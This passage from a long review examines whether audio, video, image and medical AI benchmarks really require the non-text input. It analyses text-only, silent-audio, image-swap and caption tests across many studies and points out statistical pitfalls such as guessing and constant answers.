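Some of the improvement may have come from learning to answer in the required form. Qwen2-Audio gave an answer that wasn't among the options on 17.2% of MMAU questions before GRPO and 7.6% afterward. The share of questions on which it chose a wrong option fell less, from 37.6% to 32.4%.

After training, the model chose a listed option on an additional 9.6% of the questions, which could account for part of its 14.8-point gain. Random guesses on those questions would add roughly 2.4 points. At the original model's accuracy when it chose a listed option (54.6%), they would add roughly 5.2 points, or about a third of the gain. They could add at most 9.6 points, if every answer were correct.

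Counting only the questions on which a model chose a listed option also removes the effect. By that measure, GRPO's improvement to Qwen2-Audio's accuracy falls from 14.8 points to 10.3, and R1-AQA's advantage over the original model falls from 23.4 points to 14.7. These figures are estimates, because the questions that caused invalid answers may be harder than the rest.

Learning to choose an option would raise scores with silence as well as with audio, without improving a model's ability to process audio or exploiting shortcuts in the question's text. It could explain why training on science questions helped Qwen2-Audio answer questions about sound. The study counts invalid answers only for the runs with real audio, so its results don't show how much of the 11.2-point gain with silence comes from learning to choose an option. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, on which Ke-Omni-R-7B and Omni-R1 are based,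 gave invalid answers to only 0.4% of the questions, which may be why those two models gained so little with silence.

### Taking away the options

The researchers also removed the answer options and had a language model judge whether each free-form reply meant the same as the correct answer. Most of the gains disappeared. On MMAU, GRPO's improvement to Qwen2-Audio shrank from 14.8 points to 2.3 and Audio-Reasoner's from 20.5 to 1.3, while R1-AQA's 23.4-point gain became a loss of 0.9. Training without options didn't restore the gains, with GRPO adding 2.0 points and VCRL 3.0.

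One question asks which nursery rhyme someone is whistling. The original model answers "London Bridge Is Falling Down", while the model trained with GRPO correctly answers "Mary Had a Little Lamb". But the trained model also chooses "Mary Had a Little Lamb" when given only silence. When given the whistling without the answer options, it answers "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star".

The study concludes that the training taught models to use cues in the questions and options. That is probably part of the explanation, but the lack of gains on open questions doesn't prove it. Removing the options also removes any benefit from learning to choose among them, and open questions require more precise answers. Under the judge's instructions, "an instrument" is wrong when the correct answer is "Bass Guitar", but a model that can tell only that an instrument is playing could still rule out some options on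 a multiple-choice test.

### Gains that depend on the sound

The results on MMAR are the best evidence that some of the training improved how models use audio. The gains were small, but most of them depended on having sound in both training and testing. GRPO raised Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's score by 3.4 points when the model was tested with the recordings and by 0.7 when it was tested with silence. Averaged over the four methods, training on silence raised this model's MMAR score by 0.2 points, compared with about 2.7 for training on real recordings.

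The study's analysis of individual questions supports the same conclusion. It takes questions that a model got wrong before training and right afterward, and checks whether the model still gets them right when silence replaces the audio. For Qwen2-Audio trained with GRPO, 122 such questions on MMAU fit the study's categories, and the trained model got 69 of them (57%) wrong with silence. For Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, the share was 62%. The paper emphasizes that only a handful of these corrections also survived without the answer options, but more than half of them needed the audio.

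This is compatible with most of the overall gain remaining when silence replaces the recording, because some of the points gained with silence can come from questions the model already answered correctly with the recording. The ratio of 11.2 to 14.8 therefore doesn't mean that three quarters of the newly correct answers don't depend on the audio.

*Measuring Audio's Impact on Correctness* suggests choosing training questions by whether models can answer them without the audio. Qwen2.5-Omni was first trained on a mixture of questions, then trained with GRPO only on those that at least two of three filtering models had answered incorrectly when given silence instead of the audio. This improved its scores on the MMAR and MMSU questions that passed the same filter. Applying GRPO to a mixture of questions improved those scores little and sometimes lowered them.

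But a question that three models can't answer when given silence may still contain patterns that a fourth can learn. In the October 2026 study, the model trained in this way gained 8.3 points on MMAR with audio and 7.0 with silence, so better use of the audio is unlikely to explain all of its improvement.

*Audio-R1* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning on automatically constructed tasks whose answers depend on the content and structure of the recording. It reports that this improves scores on other audio benchmarks much more than supervised fine-tuning on the same tasks. Repeating the comparison with silent audio would show how much of the difference depends on the recordings.

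*Mizar* (2026) makes that comparison for a small audio model of the same name and a rival called Mellow. Replacing the audio with silence lowered Mizar's MMAU score by 8.2 points and Mellow's by 5.8, so about 2.4 points of Mizar's lead depended on the recordings. The rest of its lead remained without the sound.

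## Vision and video cases

Fine-tuning on 10,000 spatial questions raised the video model LLaVA-Video-7B's score on VSI-Bench by 20.4 points. Brown and colleagues found that the same training raised the model's score by 18.8 points when it was tested without the video.

| LLaVA-Video-7B | With video (%) | Without video (%) | Modality gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 |
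| After fine-tuning | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Change | 20.4 | 18.8 | 1.6 |

The training questions used VSI-Bench's templates for seven of its eight tasks. The scenes came from the training splits of the scanned-room collections that the benchmark uses. Each scene had at most 20 questions of each type.

Interpreting these results takes two baselines, the model's own score without video and the 34.0% for always giving the most frequent answer to each task. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 10.8 points more with video than without, so it was using the video. Comparing it only with the constant answer, which it beat by just 2.7 points, could wrongly suggest that it ignored the video. That lead was small because the model had not learned which answers were most common in the benchmark. After fine-tuning, the model with video beat the constant answer by 23.1 points, but the text alone was enough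 for 10.7 of those points, so the whole lead can't be credited to better spatial understanding.

The gap grew by just 1.6 points. This doesn't rule out that the model also got better at using video, because it may now be able to answer some of the same questions from the text alone. On a version of VSI-Bench without the most guessable questions, the gap grew by 5.6 points.

### Higher scores from a larger language model

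A larger language model can also raise a score on a visual benchmark without better vision. In the LLaVA-OneVision comparison mentioned earlier, using a larger language model raised MMMU scores more than adding images did. Brown and colleagues write that the same is true of Video-MME, a general video benchmark, but in their chart's caption they describe the two gains as roughly equal.

*Watch Before You Answer* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much newer models can score from text alone. The 17 models received the questions and options from three video benchmarks, but no video or subtitles. The table shows some of the results in percent.

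| Model, without video | Video-MME | Video-MMMU | MMVU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance | 25.0 | 9.8 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 39.2 | 29.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 44.3 | 43.9 | 56.0 |
| GPT-5 | 48.2 | 41.0 | 57.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.3 | 52.7 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2 | 61.1 | 63.4 |

Without the video, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 2.8 to 8.4 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer could therefore report a gain of that size on these benchmarks even if the new model processed video no better than the old one. Zhang and colleagues add that the points gained from video often stayed flat or fell as models improved, though this doesn't necessarily mean that vision stopped improving.

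The paper's headline figure, that models can answer 40 to 60% of the questions from text alone, includes lucky guesses. After correction for guessing, Gemini 3.1 Pro can answer about 44% of Video-MME, 57% of Video-MMMU and 54% of MMVU from the text. For GPT-5, the figures are 31%, 35% and 47%.

Correcting for chance also changes how much of a model's score with video can be explained by text alone. With 64 frames per video, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 62.3% on Video-MME, 46.6% on Video-MMMU and 62.6% on MMVU. Its chance-corrected retention ratios are 38%, 54% and 67%, so text accounts for most of its above-chance score on Video-MMMU and MMVU, but not on Video-MME.

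Some questions contain obvious clues to their answers. One Video-MME question asks why someone hit a car with a hammer, and the only sensible answer among the options is to show how solid the car is. Another asks which item isn't in a makeup bag, and the options are a freckle pen, a sponge, lip balm and a sleep mask.

Video-MME reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored less than 15% without the video and cited this as evidence that the questions require it. But random guessing would score 25%, so a result that low suggests a faulty run. Zhang and colleagues found that the model often refused to answer. When prompted to guess rather than refuse, it scored 41.4%.

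### Training on questions that need the video

Guessable questions are also common in training data. Without seeing the images or videos, GPT-5-mini correctly answered 30.9% of the 263,071 questions in Video-R1-260K, a popular training set. Zhang and colleagues removed these questions and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the rest with GRPO. With 64 frames per video, the trained model averaged 59.5% on the three benchmarks, compared with 57.2% for the original model and 53.3% for one trained on the full set.

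They conclude that questions a model can answer from text hold back its visual learning. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Two thirds of the 6.2-point difference between the trained models comes from MMVU, where Video-R1, the model trained on the full set, scored 53.2%, far below the original model's 62.6%. But Video-R1 also had a supervised warm-up before reinforcement learning. A version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with only supervised fine-tuning scored 55.4% on MMVU, so the warm-up could explain much of the loss. A fairer comparison would train the original model on the full set with GRPO alone.

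### Captions in place of images

*Seeing Is Not Reasoning* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on nine image benchmarks, both with the images removed and with captions in their place. Removing an image shows whether a model needs it to answer, while substituting a caption shows whether the model needs anything that a short description leaves out. The study is a blog post from May 2026, and its suggested citation is to the post itself and mentions no separate paper.

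InternVL3-14B wrote the captions for every test. The researchers also ran the models with no image, a white image and random noise. A language model judged the answers and agreed with a second language model on about 97% of a sample, but the post doesn't mention a check against human graders. The table gives average scores in percent for six of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | With image | Without image |
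| --- | --- | --- |
| CLEVR (computer-generated shapes) | 88.8 | 38.2 |
| CountBench (counting objects) | 78.6 | 9.5 |
| RefCOCO (describing a marked region) | 73.5 | 1.6 |
| InfoVQA (infographics) | 66.0 | 16.9 |
| MMMU (college-level questions) | 46.5 | 42.7 |
| RealWorldQA (photographs) | 5.5 | 6.1 |

On MMMU, the models lost only 3.8 points without the images. The ratios in the post imply that they averaged about 49% with captions, slightly more than with the images.

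The two tests can give different results, as they did on CountBench, where the models could hardly answer the questions without an image but regained nearly all of their accuracy with captions. Presumably the captions often included the number of objects, so the captioning model had already counted them. Captions contain information from the image, so a good score with them doesn't mean that the answers can be guessed from the questions alone.

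Captions also leave things out or get them wrong. In one CLEVR scene, a yellow cube is partly hidden behind another object, and the caption says it appears "cylindrical or rounded". A model correctly answered that the object was a cube when given the image, but answered that it was a cylinder when given the caption.

The RealWorldQA result probably reflects a problem with the run. One of the benchmark's questions asks which of three objects is smallest, and guessing would answer such a question correctly about a third of the time. The models averaged only 5.5% with the images, which suggests that their answers were in the wrong form or that the judge marked them incorrectly. The small difference between scores with and without images is therefore weak evidence about the benchmark.

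On MMMU, the 30-billion-parameter version of InternVL3.5 scored lower with images (45.3%) than without them (about 48%) or with captions instead (about 57%). Fu and colleagues suggest that the model recalls answers from its text training and that the image interferes. But a fault in how the images reached the model could produce the same pattern. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B's results were more as expected, at 58.0% with images, about 55% with captions and about 46% with neither.

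Fu and colleagues also found that larger models depended slightly less on images. Across the nine benchmarks, scores without the image fell by 73 to 74% for the smallest models in two of the families and by 68 to 70% for the 30-billion-parameter models. This fits the results above for larger language models, but the difference is small, and the average includes three benchmarks on which the models scored below 10% even with the images.

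### Earlier warnings and what followed

Researchers have known since at least 2024, when Chen and colleagues introduced MMStar, that models can answer some MMMU questions without the image. According to Fu and colleagues' summary, the MMStar paper found that this was true of roughly half the questions in six popular benchmarks. MMStar leaves such questions out, and MMMU-Pro, a later version of MMMU, uses a similar filter.

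A year before MMStar, *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) described a related problem in caption matching, where a model must pick the caption that fits an image. Designers often made the wrong caption by changing the right one, for example by turning "a man riding a horse" into "a horse riding a man". A language model that rates only a sentence's plausibility would choose the first caption without the image. *SugarCrepe* reported that such text-only models outscored vision models on several existing benchmarks.

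One remedy is to pair two captions with two images, so that each caption is right once. A model that chooses the more plausible caption both times then scores exactly 50%. Winoground does this for images, with captions that differ only in word order, and Vinoground does it for videos. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a large audit of video benchmarks, reports a text-only score of 50.0% on Vinoground, compared with 82 to 86% for models that saw 32 frames. On VITATECS, another two-option video benchmark, the text-only score was 78.3%.

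*TimeBlind* (2026) also uses pairs of videos. GPT-5 scored 77.3% with the videos and 47.3% without them, and chance is 50%. GPT-5's instance accuracy, which requires telling the two videos in a pair apart, fell from 46.3% to 1.5%. Song and colleagues got almost the same plain text-only score, 47.5%, with newer models.

### An audit of 115 video benchmarks

Song and colleagues tested 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks, using up to 300 questions from most of them. They gave Claude Opus 5 the answer options alone, then gave it and Gemini 3.5 Flash the questions as well. Other tests used answers to similar questions, a single frame or captions, and shuffled or shortened videos. A benchmark "breaks" at the first test whose score is within five points of Gemini 3.5 Flash's score with the full video, usually 32 frames.

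Of the 115 benchmarks, 17 failed when tested with the answer options alone, 13 more failed with the question added, and another five failed when answers to other questions were used. In total, 35 failed without any video frames, while 38 passed every test. These six benchmarks show how much the results can differ (scores in percent).

| Benchmark | Chance | Text only | 32 frames |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
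| VAU-Bench | 25.0 | 96.0 | 94.4 |
| VF-Eval | 25.0 | 83.3 | 84.0 |
| ReXTime | 25.0 | 84.3 | 91.8 |
| EgoPlan-Bench | 25.0 | 33.0 | 29.3 |
| VNBench | 25.0 | 26.0 | 73.9 |
| UCF101-AD | 9.1 | 7.3 | 46.7 |

The text alone reveals almost all the answers on VAU-Bench and apparently none on VNBench or UCF101-AD. On EgoPlan-Bench, the gap between scores with and without video is small because the model given the frames did little better than guessing. The rule for counting a benchmark as broken doesn't distinguish this from text that reveals the answers, so some of the 35 benchmarks may be too hard for the model given the video rather than especially easy to guess.

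Newer benchmarks did worse, with 34% of those from 2025 and 2026 breaking before any visual input, compared with 19% of those released through 2024. Song and colleagues suggest that language models, which now write or refine many of the questions, leave clues in the text. That is plausible, but only 26 of the benchmarks are from the earlier period and five of them broke, so the difference could be due to chance.

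A text-only run also can't show whether a benchmark needs video or just a picture. On the 51 benchmarks that reached this stage of the audit with complete results, models that saw the frames in random order kept a median of 96% of their accuracy. The papers for 15 of these benchmarks claim to test reasoning about time, yet models kept more than 90% of their accuracy on six of them. High retention means that the order of events has little effect on the score, though the frames themselves may still matter.

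### Frontier models without the video

Song and colleagues then used the audit to choose 840 difficult questions for a new benchmark, Video-Index. The table shows results in percent. The first four models worked as agents, with tools for inspecting the video.

| | With video | Without video |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.3 | 18.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 71.5 | 20.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.6 | 24.9 |
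| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.7 | 23.9 |
| People | 55.0 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, without tools | 9.5 | 1.4 |

Without video, the frontier models scored about as well as random guessing would on questions with four or five options. GPT-6 Astra scored 60.6 points higher with the video, so the text alone can't explain its high score.

During screening, Song and colleagues removed every question that Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly from the text, the options or a single frame, so its 1.4% score without video is mostly a result of how they chose the questions. The screening probably lowered its score with video too, because they also removed questions that a smaller model from the same family could answer from the frames.

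On a benchmark without such screening, frontier models can score about as well without the video as with it. *DementiaCare-Bench* (2026), a video benchmark about dementia care, reports each model's text-only score and its best score with video across several frame counts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83.7% both ways. Gemma-3-27B gained 0.3 points from the video, and two large Qwen3-VL models lost 1.8 and 0.2 points. The comparison favors video, because each model's video score is the best of several settings.

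Weaker models did gain from the same videos. Keye-VL-8B rose from 62.5% to 75.0%, and MiniCPM-V-2.6 from 53.2% to 59.9%. The videos evidently contain useful information, but the strongest models could answer most of the relevant questions without them. A designer who tested only Keye-VL-8B would greatly overestimate how much a frontier model's score depends on video.

Asadi and colleagues found that four frontier models kept an average of 70 to 80% of their accuracy on six image benchmarks when the images were removed, before any correction for guessing. This is harder to measure with some newer models. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, GPT-5.5 returned an empty response to 79% of 4,751 questions without the image and to 38% with it. Only 805 questions had usable answers both with and without the image, and these aren't a random sample. The study also reports that, for 46%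 of the questions, at least one of its five models was right without the image. But at least one of five random guessers would be right on 97% of yes-or-no questions, and the study itself puts little weight on such questions.

### What a fall to chance can mean

A score that falls to chance without the image usually suggests that a benchmark requires vision, but a model can also score at chance by giving the same answer to every question. On a balanced set of 300 yes-or-no questions, Lan and colleagues found that LLaVA's accuracy fell from 94% to 50% without the image because it answered "no" every time. This shows that LLaVA needed the image to answer "yes", but not whether the wording contains clues that another model or prompt could use. When the researchers blacked out half of each image, LLaVA still scored 88%.

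Text-only results also depend on the model used. *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026) tests memory of long first-person recordings. Given only the text of 1,017 four-option questions about one person's recordings, Qwen3-8B scored 23.8%, slightly below the 25% expected by chance, and the paper concludes that the text gives away little about the answers. But an 8-billion-parameter model is a weak test of this. On Video-MMMU, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 14 points higher than the 7-billion-parameter version from the same text, so a frontier model might also score higher than Qwen3-8B on the SuperMemory-VQA text.

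Models tend to score lower without the image when questions are open-ended, because they have no answer options to guess from. Singla and colleagues took 540 images and their original questions from 21 existing benchmarks. Six open-weight models answered 40 to 69% of the original questions correctly with the image and 5 to 9% without it. The new versions of the questions were also open-ended, which helps explain the low scores mentioned earlier. The drop is convincing evidence that these models used the images, but Singla and colleagues didn't run the proprietary models without images, and those models might know or infer more of the answers.

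An average can also hide large differences between tasks. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?*, three open-weight models lost up to 60 points on some tasks without the images and almost nothing on others. Many of the scores that barely dropped came from constant answers that matched a common label. On five-option questions about volume, Gemma4-31B scored 100% without the images. The options had a fixed layout, so the position of the correct option probably revealed the answer.

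## Medical cases

In one part of Lotfinia and colleagues' chest X-ray test, answering "yes" to every question scores 100%, because every finding asked about is present. Over all 2,548 questions, always answering "yes" scores 48.0% and always answering "no" scores 52.0%. Lotfinia and colleagues compare AI systems with these constant answers, with text-only models and with radiologists. They also swap, cover and replace the X-rays to find out which systems use them.

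### The chest X-ray audit

The yes-or-no questions come from three sources based on MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of hospital X-rays and reports:

- 452 questions ask about a finding that a radiologist has marked with a box on the X-ray. The answer is always "yes".
- 1,400 questions ask whether a finding is present. For each of 13 findings, 50 X-rays show it and 50 don't. Another 100 X-rays are normal, and the question is whether they show any acute abnormality.
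- 696 questions ask whether a sentence from a report describes the X-ray. The sentence contains a deliberate error in 576 of them, so "no" is correct for 83%.

Lotfinia and colleagues tested eight open-weight systems. Five receive the X-ray and the question, and two language models receive only the question. The eighth, included as a reference, receives only the X-ray and consists of one simple classifier per finding, trained on the output of the image encoder RAD-DINO.

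The text-only model MedGemma-27B-text scored 55.3% overall, higher than LLaVA-Med-7B (47.9%) and Mistral-Small-4-119B (46.6%), which both receive the X-ray. On the 452 questions where the finding is always present, it scored 91.8%, and it beat Gemma-4-26B, the best multimodal system overall, by 4.5 points on those both answered. It scored so high on these questions because it said "yes" to 92.6% of questions about whether a finding is present. LLaVA-Med said "yes" to every question it answered. Mistral-Small rarely said "yes" and got only 25 of the 452 right.

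This habit doesn't help on the 1,400 questions in the second group. In 1,300 of them, the wording is the same for the 50 X-rays that show a given finding and the 50 that don't, so a text-only model that answers consistently gets exactly half right. Its total then depends on the other 100 questions, which ask about acute abnormalities in normal X-rays. MedGemma-27B-text scored 46.4%, or 650 out of 1,400, so it must have said "yes" to the question about acute abnormalities too.

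### What the swaps measure

Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether a system uses the X-ray by keeping the question and replacing the image with another patient's. In the same-label swap, the new X-ray has the same correct answer, so a system that answered correctly should keep its answer. In the opposite-label swap, the new X-ray has the opposite correct answer, so the system should change its answer.

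Neither swap is enough alone. A system that ignores the image keeps all its answers in the same-label swap, while one that answers at random changes half of them in the opposite-label swap. The study therefore combines the two in a swap specificity premium:

premium = share changed in the opposite-label swap − share changed in the same-label swap

A perfect system scores 100. A system that ignores the image scores 0 − 0 = 0, and one that guesses at random scores 50 − 50 = 0. The table shows the results in percent and the premium in points. Both swap columns include only those questions about findings that the system originally answered correctly.

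| System | Accuracy, all questions | Balanced accuracy, image needed | Kept, same label | Changed, opposite label | Premium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vision-only reference | 72.2 | 66.0 | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8 | 63.4 | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2 | 57.4 | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0 | 61.0 | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6 | 48.9 | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 |
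| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MedGemma-27B-text | 55.3 | 53.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 40.7 | 43.3 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Always "yes" | 48.0 | 50.0 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Always "no" | 52.0 | 50.0 | n/a | n/a | n/a |

(The vision-only reference can't answer questions about report sentences, so its scores cover fewer questions.)

The first four systems clearly use the image, but not very well. Their premiums correspond to balanced accuracies of about 61 to 71% on the replacement X-rays, where guessing scores 50%. LLaVA-Med changes none of its answers, and Mistral-Small changes some, but about as often when the correct answer stays the same as when it changes.

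The swaps show that answers depend on something in the X-ray, but not necessarily on the finding itself. The replacements match only on whether the finding is present, so they can also differ in view, medical devices or other diseases. The premium stayed positive for all four systems when the researchers used only replacements with the same view. All eight systems also fell into the same categories on 1,380 questions from CheXpert, an X-ray collection from another hospital.

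How much the systems use the image varies greatly by finding. In the opposite-label swap, the four systems changed 67 to 92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, three of the four changed fewer than 6%.

### What balanced accuracy changes

For 1,976 of the questions, the correct answer depends on the X-ray. Always answering "no" to these gives 61.0% accuracy but 50% balanced accuracy. Gemma-4-26B beat MedGemma-27B-text by 10.4 points of balanced accuracy on the questions both answered. Qwen3-VL-32B beat it by 7.7 points, and MedGemma-1.5-4B beat it by 4.6.

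Plain accuracy can be misleading on the questions about report sentences. Two multimodal systems, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-VL-32B, were each about 29 points more accurate than MedGemma-27B-text, but they answered "no" more often, and "no" is usually the correct answer. Their balanced accuracies were less than one point higher, and the differences weren't significant, so the gap in plain accuracy isn't strong evidence that they compared the sentence with the X-ray.

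### Covered and replaced X-rays

Lotfinia and colleagues also placed a black rectangle over the box that a radiologist had marked. This changed 33.5% of MedGemma-1.5-4B's correct answers, 29.8% of Gemma-4-26B's and 17.5% of Qwen3-VL-32B's. A rectangle of the same size in a far corner changed only 3 to 10%, so these systems make some use of the marked area.

It's less clear whether the models use the image enough. When two radiologists read X-rays that were partly covered by boxes, one changed 38.4% of the originally correct answers and the other changed 13.3%. Some of the boxes may be in the wrong place. Two radiologists checked 120 of them, and one judged that only 58 covered the main location of the finding, while the other judged that only 47 did.

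The systems' confidence didn't show which answers depended on the marked area. Qwen3-VL-32B assigned an average probability of 82.3% to correct answers that changed when the area was covered and 93.5% to those that stayed the same.

When noise or a photograph of a cat replaced the X-ray, the three multimodal systems that use the image defaulted to "no", while the vision-only reference mostly answered "yes". It answered "yes" to 76.6% of the questions about findings with the noise and 84.0% with the cat. It kept about 65% of its correct answers in both conditions, and the wording can't explain them because it doesn't receive the question. A high retention ratio with a replacement image therefore doesn't always mean that the answers can be inferred from the text.

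### When a constant answer beats radiologists

Two radiologists read a balanced set of 200 X-rays and scored 86.0% and 82.0%. The eight systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. The radiologists saw larger images, 512 pixels wide instead of 224, which may account for some of their lead.

On a second set of 80 X-rays, all showing the finding in question, three radiologists scored 81.3%, 73.8% and 58.8%. LLaVA-Med scored 100% by answering "yes" every time, and MedGemma-27B-text scored 83.8% without access to the X-rays. A paper that reported only this set could claim that both models outperform radiologists.

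### Frontier models without the images

Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models (2.5 Pro and 3 Pro) on three general benchmarks and three medical ones. Without images, the models kept an average of 60 to 99% of their accuracy, depending on the benchmark, and the medical benchmarks were at the upper end. Asadi and colleagues suggest that medicine relies heavily on statistics, which models can learn from text, and that good expert-level visual questions are hard to write.

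They also report the percentage of questions that three of the models answered correctly without images on three benchmarks. In the table, the score without images comes before the slash and the score with images comes after it.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 43.8 / 61.5 | 44.9 / 63.5 | 32.1 / 68.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 43.9 / 65.5 | 49.2 / 65.9 | 37.9 / 77.8 |
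| MMMU-Pro (general) | 47.9 / 76.0 | 49.6 / 68.0 | 44.6 / 81.0 |

By these figures, medical and general benchmarks differ little. With chance at 20% for the two medical benchmarks and 25% for MMMU-Pro, the average corrected ratios are 46% for MicroVQA, 49% for MedXpertQA-MM and 46% for MMMU-Pro. The third medical benchmark, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes-or-no questions in this study. Guessing scores 50% on those, so a model that scores 75% with the images could get two thirds of that score by guessing. The yes-or-no format may therefore explain at least some of the apparent weakness of medical benchmarks.

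Gemini 3 Pro's figures also conflict with the paper's finding that the score without images always exceeds the points that images add. Images add 36.7 points to an image-free score of 32.1% on MicroVQA, and 39.9 points to 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM. These figures may come from a separate run with a different prompt, since Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on both benchmarks when the prompt named the dataset.

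### Exam questions that are supposed to need the image

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu et al., 2025), a Microsoft study, tested six models on case questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Each question combines a short case description with one or more images. The table shows percent accuracy for five of the models.

| Model | NEJM, with image | NEJM, without | JAMA, with image | JAMA, without |
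| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 84.8 | 74.9 |
| o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| o4-mini | 75.9 | 66.5 | 80.5 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | 69.9 | 68.9 |

Most of the models could answer the JAMA questions almost as well from the text alone as with the image. The researchers then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed require the image, with uninformative text such as "What is the diagnosis?" GPT-5 scored 66.3% on these with the image and 37.7% without it, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the image because it usually refused to answer.

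Some of the clues were in the answer options. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four distractors with options from other questions, GPT-5's score without the image fell from 37.7% to 20.0%, and its score with the image rose from 66.3% to 90.9%. They conclude that models rely on learned associations between questions and options, though the clue could also be in how the five original options relate to each other.

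Their interpretation of another test is less convincing. Replacing one distractor with "Unknown" raised scores by 5 to 8 points, which they take as a sign that models don't treat "Unknown" as a real answer when information is missing. That may be true, but the models were told to pick one of the options, and ignoring "Unknown" when guessing is enough alone to raise the chance level from 20% to 25%, because it leaves four options instead of five.

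Gu and colleagues replaced the image in 40 questions with one that made a distractor correct. GPT-5 scored 83.3% on the original versions and 51.7% on the new ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers describe this as a collapse. The results are also evidence that the models use images, because a model that ignored the image would have kept its original answers and scored at most about 17 to 19% on the new versions. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new images may also have been harder to interpret.

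In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025) chose 60 questions from an Italian medical exam that they judged to require the image. When they replaced each image with a blank one, GPT-5-mini's score fell from 88.0% to 79.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 82.8% to 77.2% and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 83.7% to 81.3%. One question asks for the plane of an MRI scan of the lower spine. Gemini correctly answered "sagittal", the side view, when given the scan. It gave the same answer when given the blank image, and described a row of vertebrae.

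GPT-4o's score fell 27.9 points, from 83.2% to 55.3%, which Felizzi and colleagues interpret as a sign of the strongest visual grounding among the four models. They recommend models like it for uses that depend on reading images. But they also report that the drop was largely due to refusals. Refusals aren't evidence that a model reads real images better, and GPT-4o scored no higher than Gemini with the images.

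### A specialist exam in Poland

*Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues, 2026) used 286 five-option questions with images from the exams that Polish doctors and dentists take to become specialists. The best model, GPT-5.6 with reasoning, scored 79.0% with the images and about 68% without them. The text-only score would be above the 60% needed to pass the written exam.

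The researchers classified 140 of the questions as depending mainly on the image. GPT-5.6 answered 73.6% of these correctly with the image and 54.3% without it. On the other 146, it scored 84.3% with the image and 80.8% without.

One sample question presents a head scan and asks which statement about the patient's condition is false. Four statements describe bleeding between the skull and the brain's outer membrane, while the fifth describes torn veins beneath that membrane, which cause a different kind of bleeding. Someone who knows the two conditions can identify the false statement without looking at the scan.

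Removing the question text lowered nearly all the models' scores more than removing the image did. Pokrywka and colleagues take this as a sign that models underuse visual evidence. But the question text often includes symptoms and test results, and without it a model isn't told what to look for. Doctors might show the same pattern, and testing them with parts of the question removed would help settle the matter. With complete questions, exam candidates averaged 70.1% on the 252 questions for which their answers were available, compared with 77.8% for GPT-5.6.

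### Training on pathology and radiology questions

A text-only result can also depend heavily on model size. In *PathoJev*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on pathology questions, including some from PathVQA, a benchmark of questions about tissue images. They tested both models on 3,362 yes-or-no questions from PathVQA. The 27-billion-parameter model scored 95.1% with the images and 86.2% without them. The 9-billion-parameter model scored 94.6% with the images but only 62.1% without them.

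The corrected ratios are 80% for the larger model and 27% for the smaller one. A researcher who tested only the smaller model would conclude that PathVQA depends mostly on the images. The larger model's result shows that the text alone is enough to score at least 86.2%, while the ten other systems in the paper's main comparison scored between 56.7% and 77.8% with the images. They hadn't received the same training, so this is a finding about the benchmark, as with Asadi and colleagues' super-guesser on ReXVQA.

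The larger model can still use images. In another test, the researchers paired slides so that a statement was true of one and false of the other. Both models gave the right slide the higher probability in about 73% of the pairs, while a text-only model did so in 51%. The smaller model was therefore no better at using the tissue images, despite its much larger loss on PathVQA.

Ma and colleagues raised a 2-billion-parameter model's score on PMC-VQA from 48.7% to 64.9% by training it on explanations from a much larger model. They say in the abstract that the model relies on image content rather than on patterns in the text, but they ran their test without images only on models that hadn't received this training. The original model's score fell to 32.9% in that test, which doesn't show how the trained model would do.

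They left out the trained versions because fine-tuning may change how much a model relies on images and make it favor common answer letters. Either change could account for part of the 16.2-point gain, so both are good reasons to test the trained versions.

### A benchmark whose text gives away little

Butsanets and colleagues designed RadImageNet-VQA, a benchmark of CT and MRI questions, to avoid such clues. The wrong options for a disease question are other diseases of the same body part, so recognizing the body part isn't enough to identify the right one. Every disease question also includes the option "no pathology seen".

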